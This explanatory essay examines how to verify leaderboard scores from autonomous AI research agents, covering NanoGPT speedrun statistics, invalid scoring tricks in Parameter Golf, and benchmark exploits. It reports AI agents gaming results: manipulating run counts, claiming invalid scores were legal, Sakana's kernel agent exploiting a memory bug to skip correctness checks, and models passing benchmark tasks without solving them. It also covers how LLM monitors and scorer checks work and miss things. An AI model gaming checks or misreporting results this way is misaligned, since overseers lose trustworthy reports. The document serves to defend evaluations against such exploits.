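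*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect's August follow-up, covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on the same track. The agents had no internet access, and some runs lasted about eight days. To claim a record, an agent has to use a fixed command that trains its recipe eight times, with seeds the agent can't change. The command saves the exact source code and all eight losses, and a frozen verifier accepts the claim if the losses average below 3.27859.

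This design was a response to earlier abuses by agents, which had manipulated the number of runs to pass the statistical test and had killed runs much too early. Requiring exactly eight runs deals with the first problem. It probably also helps with the second, because a killed run leaves no final loss, and an entrant could otherwise leave unpromising runs out of the average.

Prime Intellect also had a separate language model audit every run once an hour. After hundreds of reports found no cheating or escape from the sandbox, the company stopped the hourly audits and checked results when it looked at progress or exported the records. Those reports are reassuring about deliberate tampering, but they do little to rule out luck, because such a monitor would have nothing to report if an agent honestly tried a thousand recipes and claimed the best one. Monitors can also get simple facts wrong.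 In the May experiment, one reported the Codex agent's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had a valid run at 2,949 that it hadn't yet committed to the shared repository.

The threshold is 0.00141 below the target, and Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing by luck at roughly one in a thousand. Together these figures imply a spread between seeds. In a normal distribution, one draw in a thousand falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. The standard error of an eight-run average must therefore be about

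0.00141 / 3.09 = 0.00046,

and the standard deviation of a single run is √8 times as large:

0.00046 × √8 ≈ 0.0013.

djdumpling's measurements on the original track agree with this. Most of them fall between 0.0009 and 0.0015.

The usual test estimates the spread from the submitted runs, so a few runs that happen to land close together can pass too easily. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it works as intended only if every recipe is equally noisy. One recipe the Yale students tried, which changed the length of the training texts in stages, had a standard deviation of 0.0023. At that spread, an entry with a true mean of exactly 3.28 would pass Prime Intellect's threshold about 4% of the time, forty times the intended rate.

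The threshold also rejects good entries. An entry with a true mean of 3.279 meets the target but would pass only about 19% of the time, while one with a true mean of 3.278 would pass about 90%. Entrants with a real improvement will therefore often fail and want another try, so a contest needs a rule for retries even if everyone is honest.

Somebody should also test the verifier's arithmetic. *Leaderboard*, the rules of a shared workspace for agents on the optimizer track, requires a single run to score below 3.275. For several runs, it gives the condition (3.28 − mean) / √*n* < 0.005. A failing mean of 3.30 satisfies this condition because the left side is negative, while an excellent mean of 3.26 over four runs violates it. The intended rule was presumably (3.28 − mean) × √*n* > 0.005. A person would probably guess that, but an agent that implements the rule as written would accept the wrong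 entries.

### A thousand worthless variants

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 variants, each with a true mean of exactly 3.28, so that only luck can carry one past the threshold. Each has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

At the speedrun's standard of p < 0.01, a hundred such variants carry the same risk. Agents could realistically test that many. The runs in Prime Intellect's May archive would have been enough for about 1,300 eight-run tests, although the agents used many of those runs for quick trials.

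A false pass of this kind probably improves a result by a few tens of steps, since the baseline that the speedrun accepts at 3,250 steps passes Prime Intellect's stricter test only at 3,290. The best model in the August study, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726, and luck can't explain an improvement of 564 steps. But luck could explain much of the small gains by which leaders overtake each other. Prime Intellect also found that two runs by the same model ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so the 10-step gap between second place (2,920) and third (2,930) is almost no evidence of which model is better.

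METR (2026) measured how much selecting the best scores can inflate an agent's apparent gains. It started six long agent runs from record 78 of the original speedrun, plotted the best score each agent had found so far, and then retested the programs that produced those scores. A curve of best scores can only improve, so it includes lucky results without unlucky ones to offset them. The gains shrank on retesting, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. METR concluded that these two models "only chase noise". GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had found real improvements, but METR judged that only about 70% of the best models' contributions would meet the maintainer's standard for inclusion.

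If an agent runs 100 equally good variants once each, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0013, the best variant will on average look 0.0033 better than it is by luck alone, which is more than twice Prime Intellect's safety margin.

Optional stopping has a similar effect with a single entry. The entrant checks the p-value as the runs come in and stops as soon as it is low enough. Suppose an entrant tests at p < 0.01 after eight runs and, if that test fails, adds eight more and tests again. An entry whose true mean is exactly 3.28 then passes about 1.7% of the time instead of 1%. The risk rises with more checks, and if there is no limit on checks, the entry is certain to pass eventually. Every run in the log can be real and the calculation correct, so an adjudicator also needs to know when the entrant decided how many runs to do.

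Re-rolling, which means discarding a failed batch and starting again, is worse than adding runs because it leaves out the bad results. Ten fresh attempts at a 1% test give almost a 10% chance of a false pass. Selecting individual seeds is worse still. If an entrant ran 1,000 seeds and reported the best eight, their average would look about 0.0036 better than the true mean. One of Prime Intellect's agents seems to have recognised the problem in May, since it described trying new seeds for one configuration as a "lottery" in its log.

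Fixed seeds prevent an entrant from choosing lucky ones, but the entrant can still keep changes that happen to suit those seeds. The agents in the August study could run the official command repeatedly, and each time they saw the losses for the same eight seeds. Prime Intellect does not describe a second set of seeds that the agents had never seen.

The fixed seeds may also have been lucky from the start. Of about 100 agent runs, 42 found that training the same recipe twice on one seed gives slightly different losses, because the chips' calculations are not exactly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so several agents began comparing recipes on a shared seed. That works only if a seed that favours one recipe tends to favour similar ones. If so, the results of the 1,000 worthless variants are not independent, and the 63% is too high. But if the eight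 seeds are favourable by chance, many worthless variants can pass together, and repeating the test on the same seeds won't expose them.

### Noise in the clock

In contests that rank by speed, results also depend on luck with the hardware, and an adjudicator can add to that luck while trying to clean up the data. In July 2026, vineeth98 explained the rules of a small fine-tuning speedrun, in which entrants train an existing language model until it answers 57% of a set of maths problems correctly. The organiser reruns every record claim three times with new random seeds and takes the mean time. On one baseline, two runs took about 525 seconds, but a slow disk made the third take 953.

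vineeth98 therefore added a rule to drop and repeat any run that took more than 1.5 times the median, and the official time fell from 11:08 to 8:45. A commenter objected that a rule which removes only slow runs makes times look faster than they are. It would also fail when two of the three runs hit the same slow disk, because the median would move with them. The organiser conceded both points and withdrew the rule. The program now loads its files before the clock starts, so a slow disk no longer affects the time and nobody has to decide which runs to discard.

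The remaining variation was 2–5%, and the organiser decided to treat smaller gaps as ties. The commenter calculated that, at a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between two three-run means has a standard error of about 4%, or 20 seconds, and proposed ranking entries within that distance equally. That band is still too narrow, because two identical entries would differ by more than one standard error about a third of the time. A band of two standard errors, about 43 seconds here, would reduce that to about 5%.

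Ranking by the best run makes luck harder to rule out, because an entrant with more runs has more chances at a high score. In the Fast Gemma Challenge, agents compete to make a language model produce text quickly on a single chip. A team posting as SeaWolf-AI had a best speed of 510.58 tokens per second, and a rival had 510.84. A commenter found that the rival's figure was the best of 15 posted runs, while the team's was the best of five. The rival's runs varied by about 2 tokens per second, so its extra tries could easily account for its lead of 0.26.

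The commenter suggested ranking by the mean, which would have put SeaWolf-AI's team ahead, at 510.09 against 507.14. The team replied that its average was misleading because entrants choose which runs to post. Its 23 unselected runs from that day averaged 507.11. A mean is therefore no better than a maximum unless the organiser fixes the number of runs in advance and publishes all of them. At the time, 574 of the contest's 714 results were awaiting verification.

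### What the remedies cost

The following costs assume that single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0013, as on the NanoGPT speedrun.

| Remedy | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin of 0.005 nats | Small gains due to luck | Large lucky gains after heavy selection | About 2 each for the old and new entries |
| Fresh seeds chosen after submission | Selected seeds and recipes fitted to known seeds | Luck across many submitted claims | 8 per claim |
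| One verification per code version | Re-rolling the same program | Copies with trivial edits | None extra |
| Stricter threshold for 1,000 claims | Luck across the claims counted | Tries that nobody disclosed | 16 per claim instead of 8 |

A minimum margin, such as the 0.005 nats used in Parameter Golf, is the protection that takes the least effort. The number of runs needed to establish a gain rises with the inverse square of its size. For a 90% chance of detecting a real gain at p < 0.01, an adjudicator needs about two runs each of the old and new entries if the gain is 0.005 nats, and 44 of each if it is 0.001. But a wide margin excludes real but small improvements, which have produced much of the NanoGPT speedrun's progress. Running both entries on the same fresh seeds can reduce the number of runs considerably, to a tenth if 90% of the variance is common to both entries.

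Testing on fresh seeds gives the most protection against luck for the money. The entrant submits a final version of the code, and the adjudicator then draws seeds that nobody has used. The entrant could not have selected for luck on those seeds, however many variants they tried in private. An entry with no real improvement that passed the entrant's own tests still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing an eight-run test at Prime Intellect's threshold. The seeds need replacing after each claim, because any test set becomes less reliable when entrants see it repeatedly. A run on the optimizer track takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), so eight runs occupy a machine for between two hours and two hours 40 minutes.

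An adjudicator can save runs by doing two first and rejecting the entry if they average above 3.28. This would reject half of the entries with a true mean of exactly 3.28 and nearly all clearly worse entries, while an entry at 3.278 would have about a 1.5% chance of being wrongly rejected. Stopping early doesn't increase the number of false passes as long as the adjudicator stops only to reject.

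vineeth98's contest allows one verification per version of the code, which prevents an entrant from resubmitting the same program until a lucky batch comes up. It costs nothing, but an agent can change an irrelevant line and present the result as a new version. A limit on verifications per entrant per week would be harder to evade, provided that entrants can't simply open more accounts.

To keep the chance of any false pass among 1,000 claims below 1%, each claim's false-pass probability must be no more than one in 100,000. With the same margin of 0.00141, this stricter threshold only doubles the number of runs, from 8 to 16. An organiser who doesn't know how many claims will arrive can allow the *k*-th claim a false-pass probability of 0.01 / (*k*(*k* + 1)). These allowances add up to no more than 1% however long the contest lasts. The first claim would need 6 runs, the hundredth 20 and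 the thousandth 27. Such tiny probabilities depend on the far tail of the normal distribution, which nobody can check with a few dozen runs, so they are more useful for setting the number of runs than as literal odds.

If entrants supply their own runs, the count of claims must include their private attempts, and adjudicators rarely know how many there were. METR complains that the public record for the four speedrun records credited to agents includes neither the failed attempts nor the computing power used. If the adjudicator reruns each claim with fresh seeds, only the claims that reach the queue need to be counted. Checking the thousandth claim would take 27 runs, or between seven and nine hours on one machine.

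## What happened when entries broke the score in Parameter Golf?

The NanoGPT speedrun lets entrants score the text however they like, as long as the result is a valid probability. Entrants to Parameter Golf worked under a looser rule, "Evaluation methods are unrestricted", and by late March 2026 some were claiming scores about a tenth of the best honest one (lower is better). Extra runs would not have exposed these claims. In aamodbhatt's pull request 868, three seeds gave 0.118 bits per byte and differed by less than 0.0001, so chance did not explain the low score.

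Every Parameter Golf entry was a pull request, a numbered proposal to change the files in a shared code repository. Other GitHub users could comment on each one, so many of the arguments about these scores are public.

### The rules and the verified record

OpenAI's terms scheduled the contest for 18 March to 30 April. Besides the limits of 16 MB and ten minutes of training, entrants had a separate ten-minute limit for evaluation on the same eight chips. A plain evaluation of such a small model takes much less time, so entrants could run heavy computation during the test. Most of the disputes were about how they used the extra time.

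The terms also bar entries "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means". Taken literally, this rule could exclude much of what coding agents produced. OpenAI evidently didn't read it that way, since it described the wide use of agents as one of the most exciting parts of the contest in its review.

With the starting vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the required gain of 0.005 nats per token is about 0.003 bits per byte. More than 1,000 people submitted about 2,000 entries. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, the verified record fell from 1.2244 to about 1.12 in the first six days, mostly through better evaluation and more compact weights. It reached 1.064 a month later and 1.058 by the deadline.

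Some of those records did not meet the written standard. In late April, cocohearts proposed on the organisers' behalf, in *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, to add a chain of six records accepted at p < 0.25 instead of the required 0.01. At that looser threshold, an entry whose true gain falls just short of the requirement can pass almost one time in four.

Hardware made small gains even harder to judge. The entrant anthonymaio rented nominally identical machines in three regions and found that one took 91 milliseconds per training step while another took 216. Because the contest fixed the training time, the faster machine trained on 2.4 times as much text. OpenAI reran every entry on the record leaderboard, which should have limited the problem there. But an entrant with a slow machine could easily have discarded a good idea.

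These ordinary measurement problems affect the second or third decimal place of the score, whereas the disputed entries claimed gains of up to a whole bit per byte.

### Training before and after scoring

Test-time training means that a model keeps learning from the test text while the scoring program works through it. One version of this is legitimate because the program scores each block of text and records the result before training the model on that block. The model can use what it learned from earlier blocks, but it has not yet trained on the block being scored.

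The score-first rule can be stated precisely in terms of compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and bits per byte is the number of bits in the compressed file for each byte of the original. If the sender encodes each block before training on it, a receiver with the same program can decode the first block, train on it exactly as the sender did, and use the improved model to decode the second. If the sender trains on a block before encoding it, the receiver would need that block's text to reproduce the model that decodes it, so the score describes a file that nobody could read.

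samacqua's pull request 77 used the legitimate version. It adapted a small set of extra weights to each document, trained only on parts it had already scored, and reset the weights before the next document. OpenAI chose it as one of nine record entries to highlight.

minh-stakc's pull request 642 also adapted extra weights to each document, but went through the document five times. Each pass scored all the text again with weights that had already trained on it, and only the last pass counted. The score fell from 1.1266 without this training to 0.8173 with it. minh-stakc was already testing eight passes and hoped to get below 0.7. The organiser valerio-oai closed the entry as "equivalent to training on test", and no defence appears in the thread. The first pass on its own would have been legal.

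Sarimsaljook's pull request 573 was a harder case, with a claimed score of 1.0523. The program made three separate passes over the test text, starting from a different place each time, so the model had learned different things by the time it reached a given token. In each pass, the program scored every block before training on it. After all three passes, it gave each token the lowest of its three losses.

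Another participant, andrew-medrano, objected that this chooses between predictions after seeing which one was right. Sarimsaljook answered that sliding-window evaluation, which everybody used, did the same thing. With windows that advance 64 tokens at a time, a program scores each token about 32 times with different amounts of preceding text and keeps one of those scores. Sarimsaljook argued that if each of the 32 predictions is legitimate, each of the three is too, and that no rule required a single path through the text.

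The comparison fails because the two methods choose scores differently. A sliding window keeps the score computed with the most preceding text, a choice that depends only on the token's position. Sarimsaljook's program kept the score with the lowest loss, which it could find only by knowing the correct token.

andrew-medrano also gave an extreme example: somebody could submit one prediction for every possible next token and keep whichever had no loss. Sarimsaljook replied that a loss measures the probability of the real token, so choosing the lowest "cannot fabricate performance" that the model lacks. But it can. Suppose a text is a series of coin tosses. One pass always gives heads a probability of 0.9, and another always gives tails 0.9. Neither knows anything about the coin. If the program keeps the better prediction after each toss, it records 0.9 every time, which costs 0.15 bits instead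 of the 1 bit that a fair toss deserves. It has credited heads and tails with a total probability of 1.8.

With three passes the total can reach 3, which gives an entry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 unearned bits per token. The actual excess in pull request 573 was certainly much smaller, because the three passes mostly agreed.

The order of the text was another problem. rfgordan asked how a pass could avoid learning from later parts of a document before scoring earlier ones. Sarimsaljook said each pass kept the original order and only rotated the starting point. But a pass that starts in the middle and wraps around reaches the beginning last, after training on everything that follows it.

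valerio-oai ruled the entry invalid because repeatedly scoring, adapting and choosing the best loss "is the same as training on the eval set". The decision was right, although andrew-medrano's reason was more useful. "Don't train on the test" is a rule about the order of operations, and the next wave of entries kept the order and still credited the possible answers with too much probability.

Another entry broke the same rule, apparently by accident. In the discussion of cocohearts's pull request 1900, codemath3000 pointed out that pull request 1530, one of the proposed records, warmed up its software by running training steps on real test tokens before scoring began. Its author had found that the effect was within the normal variation between runs and offered to use made-up tokens instead. An adjudicator can treat that change as a repair, because the fault doesn't explain the score.

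### How the hashed n-gram cache works

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. As the program scores the text, an n-gram cache counts which tokens follow each short run of tokens, called the context, and uses those counts to predict the next token. If "terms and" has appeared ten times and "conditions" followed it nine times, the cache gives "conditions" a probability of 0.9. The program then mixes this prediction with the language model's.

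The method is decades old and obeys the score-first rule as long as the program counts each token only after scoring it. It should help a little because web pages contain a lot of repeated text. RoyiRa's pull request 880 looked for repeated runs of up to 48 tokens, such as cookie banners and navigation menus. RoyiRa claimed a score of 0.1003, while the same models scored about 1.127 without these additions.

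Exact counts always give valid probabilities. Each time a context appears, one token follows it, so the counts for all possible next tokens add up to the count for the context. Dividing each token's count by the context's count therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Because a long text contains too many different contexts to keep exact counts, the entrants used hashing, which turns any context into the number of a bucket in a table of fixed size. One table counted contexts, and a second counted pairs of a context and the token that followed. Different contexts often land in the same bucket, which is called a collision, and their counts are then merged. To score a token, the program divided the count in the pair's bucket by the count in the context's bucket.

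Suppose each table has about a million buckets and has already counted 62 million tokens, roughly the length of the test text. The average bucket then holds a count of 59 from unrelated text. The bucket for a context that has appeared only once holds about 60, with one real count and 59 from collisions. A token that has never followed this context still has a pair bucket, which holds about 59 from collisions. The program therefore gives that token a probability of 59/60, or 98%, and would give almost every other token in the vocabulary the same probability.

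Let *V* be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *L* the average number of unrelated counts per bucket, and *n*_c the number of times the context has really appeared. The real pair counts add up to *n*_c, and each of the *V* pair buckets adds another *L*. Each ratio has the denominator *n*_c + *L*, so the expected total is approximately

Z* = (*n*_c + *V*·*L*) / (*n*_c + *L*).

With *V* = 1,024, *L* = 59 and *n*_c = 1, this gives a total of (1 + 60,416) / 60 ≈ 1,007, when it should be 1. Dividing each ratio by 1,007 would correct the total and add log₂ 1,007 ≈ 10 bits to the loss for each token. A blind guess among 1,024 tokens also has a loss of 10 bits, so almost all of the cache's apparent advantage over guessing came from the missing division.

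Larger tables and more frequent contexts help less than one might expect:

| Times the context has appeared | Total with about 1 million buckets | Total with about 4 million buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,007 | 959 |
| 100 | 381 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 2.5 |

RoyiRa used four million buckets. Long contexts rarely repeat even a hundred times, so most of the cache's predictions would have come from the top of the table.

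The fault was easy to miss because the program never added up the values for all 1,024 tokens. It used only the value for the token that came next at each position, and 0.98 looks like a valid probability. To find the fault, somebody had to ask what values the program would have given the other 1,023 tokens.

### Tests of the cache

A cache with no information about the text can still get an almost perfect score. Suppose the program gave every token the probability of 59/60 from the example, whatever the context. The loss would be 0.024 bits per token. A token in this vocabulary covers about 2.44 bytes on average, so the score would be about 0.01 bits per byte.

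If the program had to make the values for all 1,024 tokens add up to 1, each token would get 1/1,024. That is a blind guess, which scores 10 bits per token, or 4.10 bits per byte. So a score as low as RoyiRa's 0.1003 isn't evidence that a cache has learned anything.

abaybektursun, in *RFC*, an entry and proposal numbered 886, found that smaller tables with more collisions could give better scores. For a real memory of the text this would be very odd, because mixing up more contexts should make predictions worse. abaybektursun explained that collisions push more counts over the minimum at which the program starts to trust them. The formula suggests a further reason: as *L* grows, the ratio for an unseen token gets closer to 1.

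The proposal was to limit the memory or the time per token an entry could use during evaluation. A memory limit would have been the wrong remedy because it would have forced entrants to use smaller tables, which scored better.

The clearest independent check involved an entrant trying to fix the problem. In *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU* (pull request 972), Idan3011 (2026) had reached 0.2722 and suspected that part of the gain came from inflated probabilities. The next version looked up counts for all 1,024 tokens, and its score rose to 0.3922. Idan3011 attributed the 0.12 difference to collisions and listed the entry's distributions as normalised.

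In *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* (pull request 978), AnirudhRahul (2026) read the code for #972 and found that it collected all 1,024 counts but still divided by the context count. When AnirudhRahul replaced the context count with the sum of the 1,024 counts and reran the program, the score went from 0.3922 to 1.5134, worse than the 1.1474 the language model scored without the cache.

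The program gave the model's and the cache's predictions equal weight, so even a useless cache could at most halve the probability of the correct token. That would add 1 bit per token, or 0.41 bits per byte, to the score. The corrected cache added 0.37 bits per byte, which suggests that the cache had contributed little.

AnirudhRahul ran the check only once, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 1.1. Rerunning the original code wouldn't have exposed the error, because it would presumably have given 0.3922 again. Idan3011 had found the same error, confirmed that the entire gain was a "collision artifact", and closed the entry on the day it was opened.

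Two weeks later, an automated community reviewer misclassified pull request 978 as an ordinary language-model entry and recommended accepting it, although the folder's name contained "Normalized_Ngram". The reviewer had matched patterns in the code and checked that the program loaded, but neither step tests the arithmetic.

### The ruling and its reception

The technique spread within days. On 26 March one participant's project notes listed the best two-pass cache scores as between 0.0935 and 0.1181, and described aamodbhatt's method as "likely legal". The next day the same notes included a claim of 0.0274. They also included advice to work on caches before improving the model, which was sensible if the scores were real. Paudel and Sheshappanavar eventually counted 218 submissions that used some kind of n-gram cache.

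valerio-oai closed aamodbhatt's entry on the same grounds as minh-stakc's. It went back over the early part of the text, where the cache had been nearly empty, and scored it again with counts that now included the answers. RoyiRa's entry scored each token only once, so it needed a different reason. valerio-oai ruled that hashed caches "do not renormalize correctly" and that they look at the correct token when deciding how to mix the two predictions.

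anthonymaio dates the ban to 27 March and calls it "The Rug Pull". By the evening, his entry at 0.9642 was listed as at risk. The official leaderboard had not changed since 19 March, so he couldn't tell where his older entry, a plain language model at 1.1229, now stood. He had also run out of money for computing time, and he stopped competing for six days.

His complaint about the leaderboard seems fair. If the organisers had kept it current, entrants would have seen that no cache entry had become a record. His complaint about the ban is weaker, at least as it applies to hashed caches. A number calculated from probabilities that add up to 1,000 isn't a score in bits per byte, so OpenAI didn't need a new rule to reject it. But nobody had told entrants to check the total, and the existing rule allowed anything. The terms gave OpenAI sole discretion over ambiguities and ruled out correspondence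 about them, but valerio-oai gave reasons, referred entrants to a long public discussion and invited them to try again.

Some agents were slow to take in the ruling. Commit messages, the notes programmers attach to each change, show the copying of invalid entries that OpenAI described. On 28 March, a message co-signed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 described RoyiRa's phrase cache as "proven" and "legal". On 8 April, two weeks after minh-stakc's 0.8173 entry appeared, a message co-signed by Claude Opus 4.6 still listed it among the top legal entries. The message also called a new method identical to minh-stakc's pattern, although the new method trained on the first half of each stretch of text and scored only the second half.

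Other agents did better. A message of 29 March, also co-signed by Claude Opus 4.6, recorded that the organiser had closed all of the project's cache targets and redirected the work to accepted entries. The difference was probably in what each agent had read, since a pull request has the score in its title and the ruling in a comment near the bottom of the page.

The invalid scores are a problem for research too. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 suspect entries with scores below 0.9. The scores claimed by minh-stakc, aamodbhatt, RoyiRa and Idan3011 are all below that cut-off, but it misses faulty entries that claim a smaller improvement, such as anthonymaio's banned entry at 0.9642.

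Invalid scores may have affected one of the paper's main findings. Among the 429 entries below 1.10, the paper found that a form of n-gram prediction gave by far the largest gain, 0.080. Only about 5% of those entries, or roughly 20, use the technique, so a few invalid scores between 0.9 and 1.0 would raise its average gain considerably. The analysis needs to be rerun with normalised probabilities.

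### The fault returns in April

After anthonymaio received free computing time on 2 April, he tried a technique called SLOT. For each stretch of test text, SLOT adjusts a small set of extra numbers to improve the predictions, without changing the trained model. His version fitted 1,536 numbers to the 96 tokens it was about to score. His first entry with SLOT scored 0.9462, and more adjustment steps lowered the score to 0.8637 and then 0.7406. A trial with still more steps reached 0.6633, but he judged it too aggressive to submit.

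Another participant had found the problem by changing one of the tokens in the test text. The program's predictions at other positions changed, which can't happen if every prediction depends only on earlier text. anthonymaio then built a version that adjusted the numbers using only tokens it had already scored, which scored 1.1775. He writes that this version kept about 5% of the gain, but he gives 1.1602 as the score without SLOT, so by his own figures the legal version made the model slightly worse.

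Before this, he had sent the code to seven AI models for review. All seven agreed on three bugs, but the use of the answers wasn't one of them. He tried the three fixes and each made the score worse, so he concluded that the only truth is the number the evaluation script produces. That number is a reasonable way to choose between settings of a valid program, but it doesn't show whether the program is valid.

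By then participants had written down four conditions for a valid score. Each prediction may depend only on earlier text, and it must be a complete set of probabilities that adds up to 1. The program must fix the score for each token before learning from it, and may go through the text only once. In late April, *Legality clarification*, a request for a ruling filed as issue 1872, applied these conditions to a new group of entries.

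The new entries mixed the language model with PPM, a compression method from 1984 that predicts text one byte at a time. A language model predicts whole tokens, so the entrants had to divide each token's probability among its bytes, and they did so evenly. If a token of *n* bytes had probability *p*, each byte got *p*^(1/*n*), so the byte probabilities multiplied to *p*.

*Legality clarification* found no fault with the order of operations and suggested that the second condition might also hold if bytes were counted instead of tokens. It doesn't hold, as sharpobject argued in the same discussion. leon2k2k2k gave an example in pull request 1905, *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*. Suppose the model allows three tokens. Two are two bytes long, begin with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each. The third is the single byte "b", with a probability of 0.5. Under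 the even division, the first byte of each two-byte token gets √0.25 = 0.5, so "a" gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Adding 0.5 for "b" brings the total to 1.5, when it should be 1.

leon2k2k2k, whose own entry belonged to the group, then measured the effect. The language model alone scored 1.0834. Adding PPM with the even division lowered this to 1.0324, an apparent gain of 0.051. When the report instead calculated each byte's probability correctly from the model's token probabilities, the same PPM method gave 1.1214, a loss of 0.038.

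The token " today", which includes a leading space, shows how this worked. The model gave the space a probability of 99% and, after " tod", gave the last two letters over 90%. Nearly all the uncertainty was in the "t", "o" and "d". The even division instead gave each of the six bytes a probability of 23%, so PPM could appear to improve on the model by giving the easy bytes a high probability. For this token, PPM appeared to reduce the loss by 3.99 nats, but it increased the loss by 0.17 nats when compared with the model's real predictions.

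Issue 1872 was a request for the organisers to decide either way, because a decision would "save a lot of agent-cycles" before the deadline. leon2k2k2k's report followed on 28 April, two days before the contest closed. The group's claims ranged from about 0.85 to 1.014. None became a record, since the best verified score before the deadline was 1.058.

### The check nobody required

RoyiRa's entry had a table of six constraints, each marked "Pass". It covered training time, evaluation time, file size, time spent compressing the weights, training before scoring, and the number of times the program scored each token. All six marks may well have been correct, but none covered whether the program's output was a probability distribution, a set of non-negative numbers that adds up to 1. Idan3011 did list that condition and believed the entry met it, so adding it to the table wouldn't have been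 enough unless somebody also calculated the sum.

An adjudicator can run this check without understanding the method. The adjudicator chooses a position in the test text and, for each of the 1,024 tokens, finds the probability the program would have recorded if that token had been correct there. These probabilities should add up to 1, apart from rounding. For a hashed cache the total can be in the hundreds, and for the choice between two passes in the coin example it is 1.8.

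The same test detects programs that train on a token before scoring it. If the adjudicator substitutes a different token and reruns the program, the program trains on the substitute and then gives it a high probability. This happens with every substitute, so the probabilities again tend to add up to more than 1.

A second test is necessary because a program could use later text and still produce probabilities that add up to 1. The adjudicator changes a token and checks that no earlier score changes. This test would have caught SLOT and a pass that wraps around to the beginning.

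Neither test needs the full 62 million tokens. After 3,000 tokens, a cache with a million buckets averages 0.003 unrelated counts per bucket, but the formula adds up 1,024 pair buckets. For a context that has appeared once, the total is already about 3.9.

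## How can a leaderboard trust a score when the entrant's code runs beside the scorer?

In Parameter Golf, each entrant's program calculated its own score, and some programs calculated it wrongly. Many other contests do the scoring themselves but run the entrant's code on the same machine, where it can interfere with the measurement.

An entry that can change the clock can report a false running time. If it can recognise the test inputs, it can store an answer during a practice run and return it in the timed one. The reference answers may still be in memory when the entry starts. An entry that can write to the scoring code can make any result pass. An agent with network access can look up a published solution, and a project's version history may contain the fix the task asks for.

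*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such openings are in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. The researchers gave three leading models the task descriptions, but not the scoring code, and told them to pass without solving the task. The models managed this on 323 tasks (16%), including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. One collection, SETA, accounted for 238 of the 323. A language model sorted the exploits from the honest solutions, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

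The researchers asked agents to cheat, so the 16% is the share of tasks where cheating is possible, not how often agents cheat in ordinary runs. It is probably an underestimate, since agents that could read the scoring code would find more such tasks. Fixing one flaw in a task often isn't enough, as agents found three unrelated ways to cheat on one of them.

### Sakana AI's hundredfold speedups

A GPU kernel is a small program that does one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. Faster kernels save money on every AI model that uses them. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for its chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim that the agent's kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch.

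Sakana published the kernels with its report (corresponding author Lange), in an archive it called "verified". Users of the social network X soon ran them. One measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news report reposted under Kowatek's name. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in the code.

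Sakana then issued a correction, which the technology site Hackster added to its original story, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The agent had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise the paper and its results.

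Sakana had tested its agent on KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists a common exploit that fits Sakana's description. A kernel that does nothing can pass if the scorer reads its output from memory that still holds the reference answer. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simple remedy. The scorer keeps the reference answer's memory reserved until the comparison is over, so the system can't give that memory to the entry.

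Sakana deserves some credit for releasing the kernels, because outsiders could not have found the fault so quickly from a table of speedups.

### How kernel contests check speed in 2026

GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, runs contests for the fastest kernel on a platform called KernelBot. According to the platform's description, *KernelBot*, all entries will be published after each contest. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) announced a $1.1 million prize pool for one contest.

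*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems, describes a fairly complete set of checks. The scorer runs the entry on several sets of random inputs and checks that the outputs match a reference program's within a problem-specific tolerance. It then times 50 repetitions in each of three trials, after ten untimed warm-up runs. Before each timed repetition it clears the chip's cache and copies the inputs to new memory addresses, so that an entry can't recognise them and return a stored answer. It fixes the chip's clock speed, runs each entry in its own process and checks whether anything has replaced the timing functions. A language model reads every submission's code for more complicated tricks. People review only the entries that may become the benchmark's new baseline.

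A further check uses physics. Every kernel has to do a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain amount of data, and the chip can do neither faster than its hardware allows. The minimum time is therefore

T_SOL = max(operations / computing speed, bytes moved / memory speed).

A kernel that must move 80 megabytes through memory at 8 terabytes per second can't finish in less than 10 microseconds, however clever its author. *SOL-ExecBench* also builds this limit into its score. If T_b is the baseline's time and T_k the entry's, the score is

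S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. An entry that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 60 microseconds scores 0.83, and one at the limit scores 1. A false time of 5 microseconds would score 10. In this benchmark, any time below the limit is a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating, because the limit is an estimate based on input size, and a legitimate kernel that takes advantage of repeated values could beat it.

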